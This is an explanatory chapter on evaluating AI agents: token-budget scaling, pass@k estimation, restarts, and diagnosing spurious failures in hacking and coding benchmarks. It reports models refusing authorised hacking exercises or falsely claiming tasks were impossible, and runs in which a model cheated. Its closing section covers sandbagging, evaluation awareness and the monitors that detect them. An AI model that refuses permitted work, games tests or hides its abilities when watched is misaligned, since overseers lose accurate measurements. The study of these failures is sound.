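A bill of $2,600 may reflect the size of the task rather than brute force. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons for rising costs. An AI may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more compute for a task of the same size. He separates the two by expressing the AI's cost as a fraction of what a human would cost.

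If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a model that completes a one-hour task for $5 does it for 5% of the human cost. If its successor completes an eight-hour task for $40, the fraction is still 5%, and progress like this can continue for as long as models can take on larger tasks. If the successor needs $400 instead, the fraction rises to 50%, and another tenfold increase would make the AI more expensive than the engineer. At the same hourly rate and 40 hours a week, the human version of gotree would cost $8,000 to $68,000. The $251 run cost between 0.4% and 3% of that, so the fraction could rise a lot before the AI cost as much as the engineer.

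Greenblatt expects a model's cost to rise in proportion to task length up to some point. Beyond it, each gain in length costs more and more. A better model moves that point to longer tasks. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from this shift, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the mathematical olympiad, where using much more compute relative to human cost probably mattered. His graphs use invented data, so they illustrate his argument but don't test it.

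Where answers are easy to check, Greenblatt thinks there may be a wide range in which eight times the compute doubles the time horizon. AISI's hacking results were better. Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, made the horizon 7 times as long, compared with 2.7 times at Greenblatt's rate and 20 times in strict proportion. This suggests that the models already needed more tokens per hour of human work as the budget grew over this range, but not prohibitively more.

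### Diminishing and negative returns

Steady growth on a logarithmic scale is a form of diminishing returns. If each doubling of the token budget adds five points, the gain from 1 to 2 million tokens takes one million extra tokens, while the same gain from 32 to 64 million takes 32 million. In tests on two simulated attacks, AISI found this kind of growth with no plateau up to 100 million tokens, where performance was as much as 59% higher than at 10 million.

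On easy problems, accuracy stops improving almost immediately as the token budget grows. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) limited a model's reasoning on two sets of routine mathematics problems. At 256 tokens, the smallest limit tested, accuracy was about as good as with no limit. On AIME, a harder competition, accuracy never stabilized, because some runs kept reasoning without reaching an answer at any budget.

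The shape of the curve also depends on how the benchmark awards credit. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, the strong agents earned 41% to 54% of the partial credit but completed 8% to 20% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the partial credit with about 37,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.2% with six times as many. Extra tokens seem to add very little partial credit, but the agents differ proportionally much more in how many tasks they complete.

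People may keep improving for longer than agents. METR (2026) draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than human ones and considers this accurate for most tasks today. *Humans Don't Just Sample* reports that agents attempting a two-week programming contest from 2022 stopped improving within 24 hours, while the best human contestants kept improving until the end.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared two open models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that more tokens usually meant a higher score. The paper also grouped the scores of many models by the number of tokens they used. Returns diminished in every half-year period, and beyond some number of tokens the scores usually fell. The number of tokens at the peak has generally grown over time. The decline doesn't show that any one model would have done better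 with fewer tokens, because the runs that used the most tokens came from different models than the runs at the peak.

Comparisons between long and short runs have a similar problem. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) ranked runs at each of its very long software tasks by token use. The fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. On one rewriting task, failed runs used roughly four times as many tokens as successful ones. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 27 models and found that failed runs typically took about twice as many rounds as successful ones. An agent can stop once it has solved its task, but a stuck agent keeps going, so failure may be causing the length rather than the reverse. Only 0.5% of the tokens in *SWE-Marathon* were newly generated text, and most of the rest was resent context, so a high count may reflect the scaffold more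 than the model's effort.

The clearest harm occurs when agents find a good answer and then abandon it, as they often did on HealthBench. An evaluator can measure this by drawing a second curve that scores the agent's current answer at each budget. Unlike the standard curve, this one can go down, and the gap between the two shows how much choosing better among the agent's answers would raise the score.

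## Dividing the budget: one long attempt, repeated submissions or many separate attempts

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one long attempt or ten separate attempts of a million tokens each. Within an attempt, the scaffold can also let the agent submit again after a wrong answer. The best division depends on how quickly the success rate rises with attempt length and on whether anyone can tell which answers are right.

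### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten attempts and 99% with 44. A user who needs the agent to work every time needs the chance that all k attempts succeed, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls pass^k. With an 80% chance of success per attempt, pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is above 99.9%, but pass^5 is only 33%.

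An evaluator has to estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c succeeded. Putting c/n in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. Suppose p is 50%, so that pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator makes two attempts. A quarter of the time both fail and the estimate is 0. Half the time one succeeds and the estimate is 75%. In the remaining quarter both succeed and the estimate is 100%, so the average estimate is 62.5%.

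The standard estimator looks at every possible group of k attempts among the n, and takes the share of groups that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten attempts and two successes, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Any given group of k attempts contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k, so the estimator is right on average. In the two-attempt example it gives 0, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75% when weighted by their probabilities.

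If no attempt succeeded, the estimate is zero for every k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the true probability may be higher. At the usual 95% confidence level, the success rate could still be as high as 26% after ten failures in a row, or 3% after a hundred.

With a reliable checker, the scaffold can stop at the first success. On average, (1 − p)/p failures come before it. If a failed attempt costs f and a successful one costs s, then

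expected cost per success = s + f(1 − p)/p

With p = 40%, s = $3 and f = $5, this is $10.50, the same as in the earlier example with 100 attempts. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't change this figure, because it lowers the expected spending and the chance of success in the same proportion. So if p were known, a long run of failures would be no reason to give up. It is a reason when p is unknown, because each failure is evidence that p is low.

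### Why the formula misleads across a benchmark

Suppose a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts a pass@10 of 99.9%, but the true figure is 50%. Whenever problems differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate into the formula overstates pass@k. An evaluator should estimate pass@k for each problem separately and average the results.

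Real benchmarks can be quite close to this extreme. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents on software issues. They measured how strongly the outcomes of repeated runs cluster by issue, on a scale where 1 means every run on an issue ends the same way. All four combinations of model and scaffold scored at least 0.71.

A milder case is a benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is again 50%, but the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so ten attempts leave 9% unsolved. The chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially on any single problem but much more slowly across the benchmark, because very hard problems make up more and more of what is left. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the benchmark average follows a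 power law if and only if the distribution of success rates follows one near zero. If the density at success rate p is cp^(α − 1) near zero, the unsolved share for large k is about cΓ(α)k^(−α), according to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). In the evenly spread case, c and α are both 1, so the share is about 1/k.

Differences in difficulty between problems can also reverse the ranking of two systems as the number of attempts grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with two systems and three problems. One system solves the problems with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the other with 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt per problem, the first system solves 53% on average and the second 13%. With 20 attempts, the averages are 67% and 84%. The paper says the second system overtakes the first at roughly 20 attempts,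 but calculating from these probabilities gives 11.

### Epoch AI's 32 runs

GPT-5's results flattened in this way when Epoch AI ran the model 32 times on 290 FrontierMath problems for *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). One run solved 29% on average, and all 32 together solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Other models or runs in Epoch AI's records had solved all but one of the 134 problems that GPT-5 solved. Epoch AI then drew ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, but it solved none of them.

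Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would solve less than 50% of the problems no matter how many times it ran, and that all the models of the time together would solve less than 70%. Web search helped more than repeated runs did. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that had it, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved, in half as many runs.

Later models scored well above this apparent ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on a revised version of Tier 4, a harder set than the one Epoch AI had used. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that had defeated every model. The flattening in 2025 was therefore much better evidence about GPT-5 in that scaffold than about the problems.

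Faulty questions may also explain some of the ceiling. Epoch AI assumed that about 10% of the problems contained errors, but its 2026 review flagged a third, or about 97 of the 290. Only 125 problems were unsolved in 2025, and many of those may have been impossible to answer correctly as written, regardless of the number of attempts.

### When ten short attempts beat one long one

Suppose one long attempt succeeds with probability P, and the same budget would pay for k short attempts that each succeed with probability q. The short attempts do better if 1 − (1 − q)^k is greater than P, which means

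q > 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)

If the long attempt succeeds half the time, ten short ones match it when each succeeds about 6.7% of the time. If the long attempt succeeds 90% of the time, each short one must succeed 21% of the time. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the threshold is 1.05%, so on a hard problem splitting the budget ten ways works better if each short attempt succeeds more than about a tenth as often as the long one.

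A short attempt may end before the agent can finish anything. For example, an agent might never succeed at a task with 100,000 tokens per attempt, but succeed 10% of the time with a million and 50% of the time with 10 million. With a total budget of a million tokens, a single attempt is better, because it has a 10% chance of success and ten short attempts have none. With 10 million, separate attempts are better, because ten attempts of a million tokens each have a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for one long attempt.

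### Submitting again within one attempt

A long attempt has another advantage if the agent can submit several answers, because the agent keeps everything it has learned so far. McFadyen and colleagues studied six models and compared the share of attempts whose first submission was right with the share in which any submission was right. The difference is the gain from resubmission, given here in percentage points.

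| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average gain | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 12 / 13 |

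Three submissions give nearly all the benefit on FrontierMath, but on Humanity's Last Exam, where an attempt consists mostly of many short answers, results keep improving for a dozen submissions or more.

Feedback (a verdict of right or wrong, or a score on HealthBench) clearly raised eventual success on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, while the difference on the other three benchmarks could be due to chance. Successful attempts with feedback didn't take fewer submissions than those without it, and they took slightly more on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. This fits the idea that a verdict helps mainly by keeping the agent searching. A verdict can also let an agent succeed by guessing, so McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which an agent could have answered by elimination.

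Even with feedback, most failed attempts ended because the agent kept repeating an answer it had been told was wrong. This accounted for 99% of the unsolved attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam, 86% on FrontierMath and 61% on TerminalBench. The rest ran out of tokens. On the first three, a fresh attempt might have helped more than a larger budget.

### Splitting the budget between separate attempts

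McFadyen and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if they had split one attempt's budget among ten separate attempts. These attempts share no information, unlike agents that coordinate as they work.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One attempt | Ten attempts | Gain (points) | Budget at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 |
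| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget helped most when an attempt was a series of answers to a question, and least when the agent had to build something up with tools. On the last three benchmarks, one attempt did better than ten at almost every budget tested, falling behind only near the maximum. The gain from splitting also tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with the budget split, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. On EdgeBench, one 12-hour run also scored higher than the best of six two-hour runs.

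There are only 12 FrontierMath tasks, so one task changes a single model's score by 8.3 points. The HealthBench gain is doubtful for another reason. The grading model scored 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high and a similar share at least 0.2 too low, when a score of 0.38 counted as a pass. These errors can inflate pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts passes, so one mistaken pass is enough. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of pass@10. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because its grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger models.

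The comparison also gives the long attempt and the short ones the same total budget, but they may use different amounts of it. A long attempt that ends in repeated answers leaves most of its budget unused, and ten short attempts can use more of it. This probably explains some of the benefit of splitting the budget on Humanity's Last Exam, and a scaffold that restarted a stuck agent might get the same benefit.

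### Choosing among the answers

All these figures depend on someone being able to recognise a right answer. Without a checker, ten attempts produce up to ten different answers, and the user has to pick one. On Brown and colleagues' word problems, the samples nearly always included a right answer, but the selection methods usually missed it.

Agents have the same difficulty. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found that going from one run to four raised pass@k by about half on average across search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. When the model compared its own runs two at a time and kept the better one, or took a majority vote, the result stayed below pass@k and sometimes fell as the number of runs grew. GPT-5 generally did worse as an outside judge than the models did at judging their own runs. However, Li and colleagues scored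 these judgments only on correct runs, so a model that approved everything would have scored perfectly. GPT-5 may have scored lower only because it was stricter.

Voting adds almost no compute, but it needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers. It doesn't work on proofs or programs, because two correct ones rarely look alike. It also fails when a wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% agree on the same wrong one, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right (pass@10) is 97%, but more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

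A model judge can pick out a right answer that is in the minority. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) found that a judge did better than voting on all five benchmarks tested, by 4 to 11 points. Where right answers were a small minority, the judge was ahead by 40.1 points with six candidates and 20.8 with 16. Where they made up at least a quarter of the candidates, voting was ahead by 4.0 points with six candidates and 8.2 with 16. A judge therefore seems the better choice for hard problems with few attempts, and a vote for problems that the model often gets right. But a user without a checker doesn't know which kind of problem they have.

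Generating more candidates can also improve the answer a judge selects. On open-ended questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the selected answer beat a single answer by 7.8 points with four candidates and by 17.2 points with 40. Another model did the final grading.

A judge whose scores look accurate overall can still choose badly between answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's scores with those of GPT-5.2, a stronger judge. The correlation was 0.84 across all questions but 0.54 among answers to the same question, and choosing by GPT-5-mini's scores recovered only 52% of the possible improvement. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between questions, which don't help in choosing between answers to one question. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges also had more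 difficulty picking a verified run from a group that contained four to seven flawed ones than comparing two answers. If a judge is right in 90% of comparisons and its mistakes are independent, it will prefer the right answer to each of seven wrong ones only 48% of the time.

Where tests exist, they are the best way to choose between attempts. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, used recorded runs of two models on 466 software issues to simulate trying a small model first. A large model started over if the small one ran out of time or its program failed the tests. Together they solved 73.4% of the issues, compared with 71.2% for the large model alone, and used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours. But the simulation used the benchmark's own tests to decide when to escalate, so the pair couldn't do worse than the large model. A developer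 with only partial tests would sometimes accept a bad program from the small model and never call the large one.

### When to abandon an attempt

Someone with many problems to try can abandon some of them. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is 1/(n + 2), which is 50% before the first attempt and 8% after ten failures. To solve as many problems as possible, it is therefore better to try every problem once before retrying any. On a set of famous open problems, where nearly all success rates are close to zero, the first few failures provide much less information.

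Abandoning an attempt to restart the same problem is harder to justify. The new attempt has to repeat the early work and still be more likely to succeed with the remaining budget than the old one was. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this by replaying their recorded runs. A monitor scored each run after 20,000 tokens, and the lower-scoring half started again within a total limit of 75,000. Restarting lowered the share of issues solved by 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points compared with letting every run continue. Across all the limits and thresholds they tried, continuing solved more issues with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 cases.

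The monitor failed because it had learned to recognise hard issues rather than bad attempts. Given one successful and one failed run at the same issue, it ranked the successful one higher about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A small language model trained on such pairs did no better. Published accuracy figures can easily hide this problem. A predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at the same issue would rank runs from different issues correctly 97% of the time, but it would be useless for deciding which attempt at an issue to stop.

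These were short runs, and at 20,000 tokens only a third of those in the largest collection had edited any code. There was some signal by 60,000 tokens, when the monitor ranked pairs correctly 56% of the time, but most runs had finished by then. Attempts that last for days may give clearer warnings, but there is reason for caution there too, because restarting stalled runs in the AutoLab recordings lowered the final score.

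A restart loses less if the new attempt starts with some of the old work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a monitor that stops runs early and lets the user limit the share of would-be successes it stops by mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues report that with one model and a limit of 25%, restarting from nothing raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while passing on the stopped run's edits raised it to 71.8%.

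Stopping an attempt without restarting lowers the cost per success if the share of total spending saved is larger than the share of successes lost. With a 5% limit on lost successes, the monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens, which would lower the cost per success by about 10% to 16%. *BAGEN* (2026) uses no separate monitor. It prompts the model at each turn to predict whether it can still finish within its budget, and stops the attempt if the prediction is no. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. A 4.2-point drop is about 8% of the successes of an agent that succeeds half the time, but most of the successes of one that succeeds 5% of the time. A stopping rule tuned on routine tasks could therefore end most of the attempts that would have solved a hard problem.

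The simplest rule is a time limit, which suits problems on which an attempt either succeeds early or continues for a very long time. If the right limit is unknown, a schedule that Luby and colleagues devised for randomised algorithms mixes many short runs with a few longer ones, with run lengths following the sequence 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. This schedule is never far worse than the best fixed limit. A short limit does harm when every success takes about the same amount of work, as on many of AISI's security tasks. In the two-model system that Zhou and colleagues tested, shorter limits stopped the small model on issues it would have solved. The longest limit they tried, two hours, was the cheapest, although it doubled the average time per issue from 42 to 85 minutes.

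## Finding out whether a failure is the model's or the set-up's

A model can fail a problem it would otherwise have solved because of a time limit, a missing program, a dropped connection or a refusal. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* suggests calling a failure spurious if it would disappear with slightly more elicitation effort. Spurious failures make a model look weaker than it is. A success rate doesn't show how many there are, so an evaluator has to examine the attempts to find them.

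### A procedure for examining failures

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide by researchers at AISI, METR and other organisations, advise evaluators to deal with faults in the environment before drawing conclusions about the model. A full check could go in this order:

1. Confirm that the task is solvable by putting a known solution through the agent's environment and checker. An open problem has no known solution, but a solved problem of the same form will show whether a correct answer can pass.
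2. Test the tools from inside the agent's environment, and check that the model runs with the intended settings.
3. Sort the failures by how the attempt ended: a crash, a limit, a refusal, an early stop or a wrong answer.
4. Read a sample of records from each group, and some successes.
5. Repair trivial faults that have nothing to do with the ability under test, such as a missing software package.
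6. Rerun every attempt that the fault could have affected, whatever its result.
7. Report the success rates before and after the repairs, and list the repairs.

An evaluator who sorts failures by error message alone can misclassify them. "Command not found" may mean that the evaluator forgot to install a standard tool, or that the agent tried to use one that doesn't exist. A timeout is a fair result if the agent was still working when its budget ran out, but not if the model provider's server had stalled for an hour.

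A random sample is good at finding common faults. If a fault caused one failure in ten, 30 randomly chosen records of failures will include at least one case of it 96% of the time. For rarer faults, Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at attempts that hit a limit or a tool error, tasks with very different results across repeats, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

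Evaluators can't read thousands of long records, so they also use scanners, which are programs or models that search the records for a pattern. In the guide's example, agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises. The researchers read some of the records and found that agents were declining steps as "too dangerous". They searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" but found only a few cases, because models refuse in many different ways. They then had a model grade each record for refusal instead.

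Such a scanner also makes mistakes. It may start doing the task instead of grading it, or report something that isn't in the record. Dubois and colleagues recommend making it cite the relevant passage and comparing its verdicts with those of people who haven't seen the scanner's. The comparison should include records the scanner didn't flag, to find out what it misses.

### One hundred invented failures

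Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of 20 tasks and fails 100 of the 200 attempts. The evaluator reads all the failures, fixes the trivial problems and reruns the failed attempts affected by those fixes.

| Cause of failure | Failures | Repair | Successes after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker rejected a correct answer | 4 | Correct the checker and grade again | 4 |
| One task lacked a file it needed | 10 | Add the file | 5 |
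| The connection to the tools dropped | 16 | Stabilise the connection | 8 |
| The model refused | 10 | State in the prompt that the work is authorised | 3 |
| The budget ran out | 20 | None | – |
| The model gave a wrong answer or gave up | 40 | None | – |

The repairs add 20 successes and raise the success rate from 50% to 60%. That rate is too high because the evaluator reran only failures. The connection had also dropped in 24 attempts that succeeded. When the evaluator reruns those on the stable connection, 18 succeed and six fail, since the agent doesn't solve these tasks every time. That leaves 114 successes, or 57%. The evaluator then reads the remaining successes and finds six wrong answers that the checker had accepted, which lowers the rate to 54%.

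The selective version gave only failed attempts a second chance, which raises a score even if the evaluator repairs nothing. If one in ten of the last 60 failures would succeed on a second try, rerunning them all unchanged would add another three points. The evaluator should therefore decide which faults justify a rerun before seeing how the reruns affect the score. Strictly, the evaluator should rerun all 200 attempts with the new prompt, because it could change any of their results.

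Leaving out the 40 spurious failures would be worse still. The rate would be 100 out of 160, or 62.5%, which is right only if the omitted attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. Half of them succeeded after the repairs. The 20 attempts that ran out of budget remain failures in both rates, because giving them more tokens would add a point to the performance curve rather than correct an error.

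### AISI's review of 6,390 records

AISI published a large review of this kind in October 2025, after running nine models from two developers on 71 hacking exercises. Each model had ten attempts at each exercise, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once.

The most serious fault concerned an older model that AISI calls B4. About 30% of its attempts ran to some 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted the refusal as an answer, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve tasks that the model hadn't tried.

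How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across the exercises. AISI counted an exercise as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If B4 had refused three times in ten on every exercise, it would still have made seven real attempts at each, and its score would have changed little. If it had refused every attempt at 30% of the exercises, it couldn't have solved any of those. AISI plotted one attempt by each model at ten exercises that no model solved, and B4 hardly used the command line or Python in seven of its attempts. This suggests its refusals were concentrated on certain exercises.

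Some other models began the work and then gave up. In failed attempts, three of them spent 20% to 60% of their messages claiming the task was impossible, asking for more information or giving instructions to the user. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". The newest models seldom gave up, but 31% of the records from one of them contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. AISI didn't fix these problems and rerun the attempts, so nobody knows how many more exercises the models would have solved.

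A refusal is a real failure in a test of what ordinary users get, but not in a test of what a well-funded attacker could do, because the attacker would probably find a way around it.

Such checking is fairly cheap. Searching 90 long records for one pattern cost AISI about £30. The scanner was more reliable when it read one message at a time than when it read whole records. AISI has since helped build Inspect Scout, a free tool for this kind of checking, and in October 2026 it released another, Transect, which helps evaluators check their interpretation of an attempt against the record.

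### METR's use of reasoning and developer statements

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November 2025, uses the model's reasoning traces and written statements from OpenAI as evidence alongside the test results. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. After reading many failed runs by an earlier version of the model, METR identified seven tasks as faulty. Some were ambiguous, and others required something the agent didn't have.

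Leaving out the seven tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because it examined only failed runs, as the evaluator in the invented example did at first. The same change raised the earlier GPT-5's horizon by about the same proportion, 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. Checking only failed runs can therefore distort an absolute score more than a ranking, as long as the evaluator does it for every model.

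The fault can also lie in the version of the model that the evaluator receives. During the two weeks of testing, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version under test, and METR collected its main results after that warning. An outside evaluator could easily miss such a bug, which is one reason to ask the developer about the model. OpenAI also stated that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

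By 2026, METR was relying more heavily on what developers told it. In its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself and used mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. In its most recent evaluation of this kind, published on November 9, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". The main evidence was Anthropic's questionnaire and interview, together with the model's performance on one of METR's own tasks, a contest in training a small language model quickly. Information from developers can reveal problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for, but a list of scores doesn't show which failures were spurious.

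METR's test suite had also become harder to interpret. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The full title of its November report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

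### Wasted compute in research agents

Some failures are hard to assign to either the model or the set-up. Suppose an agent calls a function that the installed version of a software library no longer supports. The environment works, and the agent can find the right function, but it uses part of its budget doing so. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of their budget agents lose this way. The two agents it tested, AIDE and ML-Master, both used GPT-5-mini, and each made ten two-hour runs on each of nine tasks that involved predicting values from tables of data.

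Both agents explored a tree of programs, in which each branch developed a different version. When a program crashed, only the step that tried to repair it received the error message, so other branches repeated the mistake. In AIDE's runs, 46% of the steps hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run.

The researchers added a "debug consultant", which records each crash in a shared list, along with any repair that worked. The scaffold then puts the known mistakes and repairs into later prompts. For AIDE, the results were:

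| | Without the consultant | With the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed at the first attempt | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Average attempts per fix | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| Steps that hit an already known bug | 46% | 7.8% |
| Runs with no valid submission | 17 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Runs that would have earned a gold medal | 22 | 38 |

ML-Master's gold medals (scores in the top 10% of human competitors) rose from 18 to 29. The model was the same throughout, so the extra medals came from the scaffold. The consultant's advice may not account for all of them, because the consultant also stops work on any branch that times out.

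The study also shows why an evaluator has to count crashes separately from weak answers. On one task, AIDE produced a valid answer in six of ten runs without the consultant and in all ten with it. Its average score was 0.969 without the consultant and 0.967 with it, which makes the consultant look slightly harmful because the first average leaves out the four failed runs.

The opposite mistake is possible when failed runs count as zero. In a separate experiment, Au and colleagues told AIDE to spend more of its budget on tuning its programs' settings, and reported gains of up to 0.388 on that same task and 0.218 on another. They took this as evidence that AIDE tunes too little. But if the four failed runs on the first task score zero, the original average is 0.581, and ten valid runs as good as the original six would raise it by 0.388. The same calculation for the other task, where three runs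 had failed, gives a gain of 0.218. The gains on these two tasks therefore probably came from preventing failed runs, with little or none from better tuning.

### When help counts as fair elicitation

Whether advice like the consultant's is fair depends partly on where it comes from. A list that the agent compiles from its own crashes is a form of memory, because it contains only what the run has already revealed. A list that a person writes after watching agents fail at the same tasks adds knowledge that a new attempt wouldn't have. Au and colleagues describe the first kind, but they also report that the median number of steps before the first valid submission fell from six to zero, because the consultant supplied the constraints before the agent wrote any code. A list built only from the current run's crashes would still be empty at that point, so some of the advice may have come from elsewhere.

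What advice to allow also depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded group could achieve should usually allow both kinds of list, since such a group would learn how its own computers behave. The advice must still be about the environment, not the answer. "This library needs the newer command" is acceptable, but "try a proof by induction" gives away part of the solution. In a test of what ordinary users get, the advice should be allowed only if the product includes it.

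To rank models, an evaluator should write the advice using separate tasks and give it to every model. Even then, it may help some models more than others. When Au and colleagues changed the search itself to encourage tuning, the change helped AIDE but could make ML-Master worse, because ML-Master kept retrying variants of a tuning program that crashed. Its memory recorded that the program had failed but not why.

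### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Prompting alone can't rule this out, because a model can hide an ability under every prompt, and its wrong answers may look like genuine mistakes. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do easily.

Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning reveals the model's intentions. METR examined 81 records with visible reasoning from that model and found no sign of sandbagging. An automatic monitor flagged seven runs, all of them false alarms. In an earlier test, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would miss some real cases even if they resembled those examples.

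Further training can provide stronger evidence. The evaluator trains the model on correct solutions to similar tasks, or rewards it for succeeding, and then tests it on new ones. If a few examples improve its results a lot, the model probably had the ability already, because a few examples can seldom teach a difficult skill. Giving the same training to a comparable model known to lack the skill helps to separate hidden ability from new learning. The method requires permission to train the model, and either correct solutions or a reliable checker. A model that doesn't improve may still have the ability, since the training may have been too weak, or the model may never have tried the approach that the evaluator meant to reward.

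The evidence in 2026 is mostly indirect. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. Based on Mythos's internal activity, a judge model classified awareness of being tested as having shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the records, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audits tested behaviour, not ability, and cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed what the model did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among the limitations that they may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

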